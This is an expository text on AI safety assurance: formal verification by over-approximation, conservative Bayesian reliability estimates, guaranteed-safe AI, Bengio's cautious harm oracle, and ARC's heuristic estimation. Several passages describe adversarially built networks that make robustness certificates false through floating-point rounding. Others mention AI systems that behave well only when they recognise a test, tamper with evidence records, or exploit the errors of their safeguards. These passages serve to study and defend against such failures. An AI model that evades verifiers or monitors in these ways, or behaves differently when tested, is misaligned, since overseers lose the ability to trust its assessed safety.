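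Let R be the set of things the real plant might do, A the set of things the model allows, and B the set of bad outcomes. The model is sound if every member of R is also in A. Suppose the model is sound and the assessor has checked that A and B have no members in common. Then the real plant can't do anything bad, because any bad behaviour in R would be in both A and B.

Now the operator learns that the pumps share a power line. This narrows R to the behaviours that are possible at a plant with a shared line. These were all in R before, so they are still in A, and the proof still holds. The cell bound grew with each fact she learned, but this limit stays at 8 bar however many facts she learns, as long as they are consistent with the model. She and the assessor can also disagree about how common shared lines are, because the proof uses no prior. The assessor doesn't need the concept of a common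 cause, provided his model lets both pumps stop at once.

Someone with less knowledge can also simplify the set of bad outcomes, as long as the simplified set still includes all of them. *Safety First* recounts an example from the AI researcher David Dalrymple. Without understanding music, you can be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The rule forbids some harmless concerts, but you need only a sound meter to check it.

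### A network with two hidden units

The same reasoning works on neural networks, and one small enough to check by hand shows what it costs. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂,

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. An analyst who uses *interval bound propagation* keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity and works forward from the inputs.

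| Quantity | Range found by intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| h₁ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Every line except the last is exact. The last line subtracts the highest value of h₂ from the lowest value of h₁ to get 0 − 1 = −1, but the network can't produce both values at once. h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The analyst ignored that the two units share their inputs. y equals 2x₂ when x₁ is at least x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, so it is never negative.

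If the network sets a valve and only values above 3 are dangerous, the intervals prove that the network is safe, and someone who knows the exact formula for y can rely on that proof. If negative values are dangerous instead, the network is still safe, but the intervals can't prove it.

### False alarms and how to remove them

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verification method *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. Interval analysis of the small network is sound but incomplete. Cousot's overview *Abstract Interpretation* explains that incomplete abstractions lead to false alarms and that complete tools for programs in general are impossible, although some industrial tools produce few or no false alarms for particular families of programs. Complete methods exist for some kinds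 of neural network, including those built from ReLU units, but the problem is NP-complete, so in practice the work can become unmanageable as networks grow.

A clearance should therefore be treated very differently from an alarm. Take 10,000 systems of which 1,000 contain a hazard, as in the earlier comparison of assessors, and suppose a sound method clears 6,000 of the 9,000 safe ones and none of the hazardous ones. Of the 4,000 systems it doesn't clear, 1,000 are hazardous, so an alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 10% to 25%, and three alarms in four are false. Someone who knows more about a system may have good reason to dismiss an alarm, but she has no such reason to dismiss a clearance unless she doubts the model.

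In *counterexample-guided refinement*, analysts use false alarms to improve the model. When the model allows bad behaviour, they try to reproduce it in the real system. If they succeed, they have found a real fault. Otherwise, the alarm is false, and they find and add the distinction that the model lacks, then check again. In the small network, the alarm is y = −1, with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. Only the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives h₂ = 1, and the real network outputs 0 for that input, so the alarm is false.

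A simple remedy is to divide the inputs into smaller regions and analyze each one separately. Szász and colleagues describe *branch-and-bound* methods, which keep dividing the regions until a sound method that needs little computation can give a definite answer for each one.

| How the analyst treats the inputs | Lowest y she can't rule out |
|---|---|
| One square | −1 |
| Four equal squares | −0.5 |
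| 10,000 equal squares | −0.01 |
| Two triangles, keeping the formulas for h₁ and h₂ | 0 |

With equal squares, however small, the lower bound on y never quite reaches 0, because in the squares along the bottom edge the interval calculation still treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. The last line uses the relation between them. Where x₁ is at most x₂, h₂ is 0 and y can't be negative. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the two x₁ terms cancel, so y is 2x₂.

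All four models include everything the network can do, so the analyst can stop whenever she runs out of time and keep the best limit she has reached. A coarse probability offers no such guarantee, because refining it can raise the estimated risk.

### Claims that do not carry over

The proof supports claims that nothing bad can happen, but not claims that something good can. For example, the assessor's model lets the pumps restart after a power cut, but the real pumps may stay off until somebody presses a reset button. In that case, the restart is one of the model's extra behaviours, like y = −1 in the network.

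It also doesn't usually show that something good will eventually happen, such as the backup pump starting. If the model is a list of states the plant can be in, the plant could stay stuck in one of them forever without leaving the list. A model made of complete histories could show that the backup will start, if it includes every real history and the backup starts in every history it includes. But a loosely drawn model usually includes some history in which the backup never starts, so the analyst can't complete the proof.

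A system can leak a secret even when its model does not and the model allows everything the system does. Suppose a control panel shows a digit, and the model allows any digit to appear with any password. Someone who watches the modelled panel learns nothing about the password. The real panel always shows the password's last digit, which the model allows, but anyone who knows this can read that digit from the panel. Secrecy depends on how the possible behaviours compare with one another, so removing some of them can destroy it.

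### Behaviour outside the model

The assessor assumed, without proving it, that his model includes everything the real plant can do. When a power fault stops both pumps at once, the water in a long pipe keeps moving for a while, then runs back and strikes the closed valves. The surge, called *water hammer*, can exceed any pressure the pumps can produce. So what the operator knows about the shared line matters after all. The model included the case where both pumps stop together, but it also capped the pressure at 8 bar, and an operator who has heard of water hammer knows that the cap is wrong.

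*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system as one factor in the quality of formal evidence. Later cases of mismatch include errors in verified cryptographic libraries. The mismatch can be tiny. In neural networks it often comes from rounding, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers store them to a limited number of digits. In an example from Szász and colleagues, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, a common format, but 1 in double precision. The order of the steps can also change the result, and parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next.

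*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that people could exploit floating-point errors systematically. It presented an efficient search for inputs on which a trained network violated a complete verifier's guarantee.

Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network that labels a number as positive or negative, using extremely small weights. An earlier, unverified program calculated the network's sensitivity to its input as 0, which would mean that no change in input could alter the label, even though a tiny change can do so near zero. The verified certifier avoids this mistake by calculating exactly, but its guarantee still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

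In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much that assumption matters. An image classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score. The certifier calculates a limit, L, on how fast the top label's lead over the others can shrink as the image changes. It approves the image if the lead is greater than L times a chosen distance, in which case no image within that distance should get a different label. L covers the worst case over all images, so the method is very cautious, and one might hope that this caution would absorb any rounding errors.

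On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter, and none for the test images at the usual distances. He then considered an adversary who controls the weights. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a computer the large intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times greater.

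The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. With a similar change to a network that classifies small colour photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. His search could miss cases, so the real numbers may be higher. An error rate of 24 in 9,549 might be acceptable in statistics but not in a proof, particularly when the person who built the network may know where the exceptions are.

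Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but swap their labels under a particular number format or order of addition. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. As with the pipes, the assurance fails for an engineer who knows which chips will run the network, because she knows of a behaviour outside the model.

Murray's own certifier can close this gap, at least for some networks. It adds a second limit, on how far rounding can move the network's scores anywhere within the chosen distance, and approves an image only if its lead covers both limits. It rejected every certificate that he had refuted and lost few correct ones, except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements recovered most of the loss. It still assumes a standard form of rounding. Murray had a computer check the theory, but he ran a separate program that nobody has verified.

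### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. It calls for a *world model* that describes what follows from the system's outputs, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them.

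They don't expect anyone to predict human behaviour accurately, so the model can allow each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set, which is how the assessor treated the pumps. Most ambitiously, they imagine models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

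Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. A related proposal would require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, which he thinks would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Another critic pointed out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software but not the landing.

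*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model has to be sound but need not be exact. For instance, one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by comparing each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. Over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable cases too, and here it would rule out some useful gene therapies.

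The example is a better answer to the complaint about exactness than to the complaint about missing hazards. The comparison may well overstate the risk of infection, but a DNA sequence can also code for a toxin, which harms people without infecting anyone. A biologist who knows this would accept the proof and still not consider the sequence safe. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm must be incomplete. An incomplete definition does no damage if it errs only by forbidding too much, as with the 80-decibel rule, but somebody has to know enough about the harms to make sure it errs only in that direction.

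Dalrymple and colleagues also answer more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a reader who knows more than the assessor. An operator who sees "the pressure never exceeds 8 bar" in a list of assumptions can recognise that water hammer breaks it, whereas a bare figure of 0.001 gives her nothing to check. But the list helps only with assumptions that somebody wrote down, and only if it is short enough to read.

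They would also let the guarantee reflect doubts about the model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps, that is 99.1% over a year if ε is one in a million, and 42% if ε is one in ten thousand. The result is an ordinary probability again, and an operator who knows of a flaw in the model can't simply adopt the assessor's ε.

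Monitoring can reduce the dependence on the model. The reply to the critics describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler backup that engineers trust. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still keep the system safe after the next step or two, and the backup takes over when that is no longer certain. A monitor can also switch to the backup when observations diverge from the model's predictions. At the water plant, this would help with a slow leak, but a pressure surge might burst the pipe before anything could respond. Even according to the reply, the approach suits power grids and supply chains much better than chatbots or other systems that depend on what particular individuals do.

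The main public test of these ideas is a programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In 2024, the programme set out to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. In May 2026, his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and will focus first on cybersecurity before ending in late 2027.

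Software is a sensible place to start, because the model can match code much more closely than it could match a human body. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that an AI system proved two theorems about working cryptographic code, and that a small trusted program checked both proofs. People still wrote the specifications and chose the abstractions in that project.

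Researchers hope to automate some of the modelling as well. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that people can formally analyze, and cites earlier work in which the error of a learned abstraction can be measured. If the error is measured on a sample of situations, the assurance is statistical, and applying it to new situations requires the same assumptions as relying on test results once a system is in use.

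## Worst-case conclusions from partly specified beliefs

An assessor needs a prior to turn test results into a probability, and if the system rarely fails, the prior can determine the answer. Suppose the assessor of the water plant tests the AI controller on 1,000 simulated pressure drops, and it switches to the backup pump correctly every time. If he began with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, he now expects about one failure per thousand pressure drops. A prior concentrated near zero would give a much lower figure from the same tests. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so they often pick a mathematically convenient one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this adds unjustified assumptions, and that these matter most when there are few or no failures.

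*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only the beliefs he can support, such as "I am 90% sure that this controller never fails". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. He updates each of them on the test results and reports the least favourable posterior. The method uses a set of distributions, as do the imprecise probabilities that can make learning harmful, but only to find out how bad the conclusion could be.

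### Ninety per cent sure of perfection

Let x be the probability that the controller fails on a *demand*, here a pressure drop it must handle. The assessor gives x = 0 a probability of 0.9 but does not say how the other 0.1 is spread over the values above zero. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of prior for catastrophic failures of an underwater robot that turns valves. If the tests are independent once x is fixed, the controller passes all n of them with probability (1 − x)ⁿ.

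Start with the priors that put the whole 0.1 on a single value q. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure probability after n successes is

E(q) = 0.1 × q × (1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ].

| Failure probability q if the controller is imperfect | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Expected failures per million demands after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.05 |
| 0.003 | 5% | 16 |
| 0.00104 | 35% | 39 |
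| 0.0001 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 1 |

A bad controller would almost certainly have failed a test, and a nearly perfect one adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between. Setting the derivative of E(q) to zero gives

(1 − q) × [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ] = 0.9 × n × q.

For n = 1,000 the solution is q ≈ 0.00104, and the expected failure probability there is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Spreading the 0.1 over several values cannot make the result any worse. Call the maximum M. Then for every q,

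0.1 × q × (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ M × [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ].

Averaging both sides over any spread of the 0.1 probability turns the left side into the numerator of the posterior expectation and the right side into M times the denominator, so the expectation is at most M. The prior with 0.9 at zero and 0.1 at 0.00104 attains this maximum. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proved in 2013 that the worst prior has this two-point form. Zhao, Robu and colleagues also give a slightly looser formula that needs no search for q, and it yields 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ here.

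Before the tests, the worst-case expected failure probability was 0.1, because any imperfection might have made the controller certain to fail. The tests lowered that figure by a factor of about 2,500.

### Who else can use the figure

An operator can adopt the limit of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ if her prior is one of those the assessor considered and she updates on the same tests. Unlike the cell bound, this limit doesn't require her to share his prior. The set of priors has to include hers, just as a sound over-approximation has to include the plant's behaviour. The limit still holds if she is more than 90% sure that the controller never fails, because E(q) falls as that probability rises.

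The uniform prior is outside the set because it assigns zero probability to perfection. Someone who began with it would have an expected failure probability of about 0.001 after the tests, roughly 25 times the assessor's "worst case".

Extra evidence can also take a person out of the set. Suppose the operator, too, was 90% sure that the controller is perfect, but then found a coding fault that is nine times as common in controllers that can fail as in those that can't. Her odds that it is perfect fall from 9:1 to 1:1. Repeating the calculation with 0.5 in place of 0.9 gives a worst case of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, seven times the assessor's. If she knows that the controller once failed on a real demand, she knows it isn't perfect. All her probability then falls on the part of the prior that the assessor left unspecified, and her worst case is a failure probability of 1, however many successes she has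 seen.

An assessor can prepare for such readers by publishing the limit for several starting beliefs. After 1,000 successes, the limit is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ for someone who was initially 50% sure of perfection, 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 90% and 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at 99%. The operator with the coding fault can then look up her own figure.

Driverless cars show how much the starting belief can change the mileage needed to demonstrate safety. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. In a widely cited study, the RAND Corporation calculated that a car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles are enough for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was only 10% sure needs 476 million. No amount of driving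 would let either assessor claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because neither stated how likely that was.

A software update weakens this evidence, even if it was probably an improvement. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 99% sure the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim for it. If he is 80% sure, he needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that being 90% sure the old version met its safety goal was a stronger starting point than being 80% sure the new one is no worse. AI developers who carry test results over from one version to the next face the same difficulty.

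### No prior is worst for every claim

Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case prior for other questions, because which prior is worst depends on the claim. The controller that is 90% likely to be perfect shows how large the resulting error can be after the same 1,000 successes.

| Claim | Where the worst prior puts the other 10% | Worst case | Answer if the assessor reuses the prior at 0.00104 |
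|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failure probability per demand | 0.00104 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chance that the failure probability is above 0.0001 | Just above 0.0001 | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands | 0.00072 | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The worst prior for a claim gives the least favourable answer of any prior in the set, so a prior borrowed from another claim gives either the same answer or one that is too optimistic. An operator who wants to know about the next 1,000 demands therefore has to ask for that calculation, and the assessor has to search the set again for the worst prior.

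Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the worst prior for a large family of cases. In each case, an assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges, gives each range a probability, and asks how likely the software is to survive a given number of future demands. The worst prior always puts each range's probability on a single point, usually an end of the range.

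Salako and Muhammad compared these worst-case conclusions with those from a uniform prior. After 4,602 demands without failure, a uniform prior gives a 99% chance that the system will survive the next 46. An assessor who keeps only the probabilities which that prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, needs 46,861 failure-free demands to make the same claim. If one failure occurs, the uniform prior requires 9,229 demands and the three-range assessor requires 52,320. With only two ranges, one failure makes the worst-case chance of survival zero, however many successes there are. Salako and Muhammad defend that result because the assessor's beliefs and evidence do not exclude a system that nearly always fails. To avoid it, the assessor needs some stated reason to think that even an imperfect system is fairly reliable.

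### When more successes lower confidence

These calculations all treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for an assessor who doubts this. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If tests are perfectly correlated, every result matches the first, so software with a failure probability of one in 10,000 is as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one.

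Suppose the assessor is 75% sure that the controller's failure probability is at most one in 100,000, and he wants to show that it is at most one in 10,000. He also allows a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 25% on failure probabilities just above one in 10,000, with 1% on perfectly correlated tests and 24% on independent tests.

| Tests without failure | Lowest confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with 1% doubt |
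|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.3% |

Even a controller that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million tests. A perfect record of that length suggests that something is wrong with the tests. They may be too easy, or the program that checks the results may be missing failures. An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would produce the same kind of record. Salako and Zhao (2022) had earlier proved in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, for continuous priors over the failure probability, any such doubt eventually drives the worst-case confidence to zero.

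There are two exceptions. If the assessor is 75% sure that the controller never fails, his confidence keeps rising towards 98.7%, because a controller that never fails would also produce a record without failures. The second exception occurs when testing produces a few failures. Perfectly correlated tests cannot produce both failures and successes, so one failure among successes rules out perfect correlation, and a long enough run of later successes can bring the worst-case confidence close to certainty. This works only if the initial doubts about correlation were small enough, and each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

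An operator who knows that the tests were realistic and the checks work can dismiss the pessimistic explanation, so she need not worry about the assessor's falling figure. If she knows that the tests were easy, she should give their results less weight than the assessor did from the start.

### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to hypotheses about how the world works. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous fails if the others outvote the member who is right. Adopting the committee's highest estimate of harm is safe, but a large committee will usually include somebody who predicts disaster. The difficulty is dismissing members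 with implausible theories without dismissing the one who is right.

Their method ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Write P(true) for the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and choose a small chance of error δ. If α is less than δ × P(true), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

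true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis kept.

This holds for every action at every point in time, and the data need not be independent. The true hypothesis generated the data, so the data seldom count heavily against it. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of its posterior ever falling below δ × P(true) is at most δ. Otherwise its posterior stays above α, and since the combined posterior can't exceed 1, the method keeps the true hypothesis.

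Suppose the assessor of the water plant adds a third hypothesis, that the controller fails in half of all years, and gives it one chance in 100,000. With δ = 5%, protecting the shared-line hypothesis, whose prior is 2%, requires an α below 0.001. An α of 0.0009 keeps both wiring hypotheses and drops the third. He then reports the shared-line risk of 0.04 instead of the average, and an operator who finds a shared line can use that figure unchanged. But the 98% of operators with separate lines get the same figure, which is 200 times their actual risk.

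The guarantee requires that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has a positive prior probability. Choosing α also requires some idea of how large that probability is. If the controller does fail in half of all years, 0.0009 was too high and the guarantee does not apply. The method also cannot keep a hypothesis that the assessor never thought of. Bengio and colleagues list deriving limits from partial explanations as an open problem. Solving it might remove the need for one hypothesis that gets everything right.

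Keeping several hypotheses can help when an AI system might tamper with the evidence. One hypothesis may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so the data don't favor the first. With a small enough α, the method very probably keeps both. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the system could then avoid ever tampering with them.

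Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a set level caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to zero, the safeguard forbade almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged over the hypotheses, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. Bengio and colleagues give no upper limit on how much harmless activity the cautious method forbids. They also leave open how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the posteriors, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

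Bengio has since built a larger programme on the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. It also suggests refusing to answer questions whose premise has a probability near zero, especially if harm could follow, because conditional probabilities become undefined or unreliable there. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a safeguard that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with saying nothing. This limits how many times greater the odds may become. People decide what counts as harm, and the system can keep several interpretations of their words in its posterior. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI of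 this kind, has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

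## Estimating an AI system's risk without knowing all about its computation

An assessor who has settled on his hypotheses must still work out what they imply, which can be the hardest part of assessing an AI system. Suppose a developer gives him every number that makes up the water plant's controller and a program that generates the situations the controller will face. Together these determine the probability of a serious failure in such a situation, and no further fact about the world could change it. But there are far too many situations to run, so he has to estimate the probability after doing only part of the calculation.

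Mathematicians often make similar estimates without a proof. Christiano and colleagues ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1,000N when N is one billion. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, and the interval contains a trillion integers, so a sensible estimate is 1,000. One can be quite confident that the answer is between 500 and 2,000, although proving this may require an unmanageable amount of checking.

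A *heuristic estimator* would turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate that reflects those arguments. Somebody else would have to supply the arguments, just as somebody has to supply the proofs that a proof checker checks. Nobody has built a general heuristic estimator, but researchers have worked out some of the properties it should have.

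### Estimates that improve with calculation

In the earlier example of the twenty digits, successive proofs moved the estimate of their sum from 90 to the true value, 78. Partial results should also change an estimate. If an argument narrows another digit to 5, 6, 7 or 8, the estimate for that digit should move from 4.5 to 6.5.

The estimate fell by 12 overall, but nobody could have foreseen this without doing some of the calculation. Christiano and colleagues make this a requirement, which they call *iterated estimation*. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. Then

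G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

With only the first digit proved, the estimate of the sum is 90.5. The estimator's forecast of its estimate after the second proof should also be 90.5. A stronger requirement, *error orthogonality*, is that the estimator should not be able to predict its error from any estimate it has already made. For example, if its risk estimates tended to be too low for systems it rated as complicated, it could improve them by adding a correction for complexity.

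Iterated estimation does for calculations what the law of total probability does for facts. If the estimator also handled sums consistently and never contradicted a proof it was given, a version of Markov's inequality would follow. For example, if it estimated a system's risk at one in a million, it would have to assign a probability of at most one in 10,000 to further calculation raising that estimate to 1% or more.

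However, the estimator produces both numbers, so it could meet the requirement while being badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues point out that a programmer could add a rule that detects questions about later estimates and answers them with the current one. So they also looked for an objective standard, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a stated collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

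This standard turned out to be hard to meet whenever two arguments overlap. One test problem was to find the average product of several random quantities that follow a joint bell curve centred on zero. For four quantities, the answer is a sum of three terms, one for each way of dividing the four into pairs. Suppose one argument calculates the first and second terms, and another calculates the second and third. Adding the results would count the second term twice. Over random problems of this kind, the best fixed weight for each argument is two thirds, but it would be 1 if the arguments had no terms in common.

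With 20 quantities there are 654,729,075 terms, and a short argument can cover a huge number of them. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating the overlap between two such arguments is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast way to do that. The result rules out a fast general way of finding the best weighted sum, and they conjecture that no other exact way of merging the arguments is fast either. In some cases, the arguments can be merged approximately. In a second test problem, an estimator that met the objective standard sometimes gave negative answers for a quantity that had to be positive. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed.

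An operator may already have her own partial analysis of a controller when she receives the assessor's. She can't tell how much weight to give each unless she knows how much of the controller's calculation both analyses cover.

### Multiplying small probabilities

Most heuristic arguments rely on the *presumption of independence*, the assumption that two quantities are unrelated until someone shows a relation. In its work on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags the assistant's suggestions as catastrophic only if they are extreme in twenty respects at once. Suppose an analyst finds one internal feature of the assistant responsible for each respect, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all twenty are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

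Suppose that one input in a million activates all twenty features. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times the estimate. The analyst could easily miss this, because each feature is still active on 1% of inputs. Any two features would coincide by chance on about 100 inputs in a million, and the special inputs raise that to only about 101. These inputs are a common cause, like the shared power line at the water plant.

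Multiplying is still a reasonable way to start, as long as the estimator revises the figure when someone points out the common cause. But an engineer who already knows about the special inputs should not be reassured by the 10⁻⁴⁰, since it is that small only because of an assumption she knows is false.

ARC gives an example in which independence fails inside the network itself. Let h be a function whose outputs, 0 and 1, look like coin tosses to anyone who can't calculate them. The first layer of the network takes an input x and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But an analyst who summarises one layer at a time loses track of where the first value came from, treats the two values as independent coin tosses, and estimates the probability of a 1 at 0.5.

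The error grows quickly when such steps are combined. If a network made twenty comparisons like this, each with a different function, and output 1 only when all of them agreed, the analyst would estimate the probability of a 1 as 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, although the network would output 1 every time. To correct the estimate, he only has to notice that both layers compute the same functions, which he can do without calculating any of their values.

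The presumption of independence can also make an estimate too high. ARC describes a logical formula with five variables and three conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". Each condition holds for 7/8 of the possible settings, so if the conditions were independent, all three would hold for (7/8)³, or 67%. All three actually hold for 20 of the 32 settings, or 62.5%. Because a heuristic estimate can err in either direction, it lacks the guarantee of a sound over-approximation, which can err only by overstating danger.

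A network can check its internal values against each other, and on any actual input, consistent values always pass. An approximate description of those values that allows impossible combinations will give the checks some chance of failing. But excluding every impossible combination also causes a problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N), but an analyst who allows only combinations that some real input produces can't give any positive figure without finding the input. ARC therefore suspects that a good estimator will have to work with averages, correlations and similar quantities that may not correspond to any complete probability distribution.

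### Random objects and selected ones

A longer formula shows more clearly when it is safe to presume independence. Suppose an AI system causes harm whenever its input satisfies a formula with 100 conditions of the same kind, each with a 7/8 chance of holding. If we presume the conditions are independent, the estimated probability of harm is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million.

If coin tosses decided whether each variable appears in the formula as "true" or "false", this figure is exactly the average over all the formulas that could have resulted. An assessor who knows only this about the formula's origin can defend the figure. But if somebody chose the formula so that "x₁ is true" appears in every condition, then every setting in which x₁ is true satisfies the formula. At least half of all inputs then cause harm, and the estimate is more than 300,000 times too low.

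A trained network is closer to the second formula, because training selects its weights from an enormous number of possibilities according to how they affect the network's behaviour. ARC therefore warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk. Like the operator who read a developer's published test results, the assessor sees the product of a selection process.

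ARC is hopeful because training had to find the weights with a limited amount of computation, so a process of roughly the same size has the information about how they were selected. ARC wants to build a parallel process that starts by treating the network as random, then updates its estimate with all the information that went into producing the network. This process would not have to find every dangerous input, because the system can't be planning to exploit an input that neither it nor training has any way to recognise.

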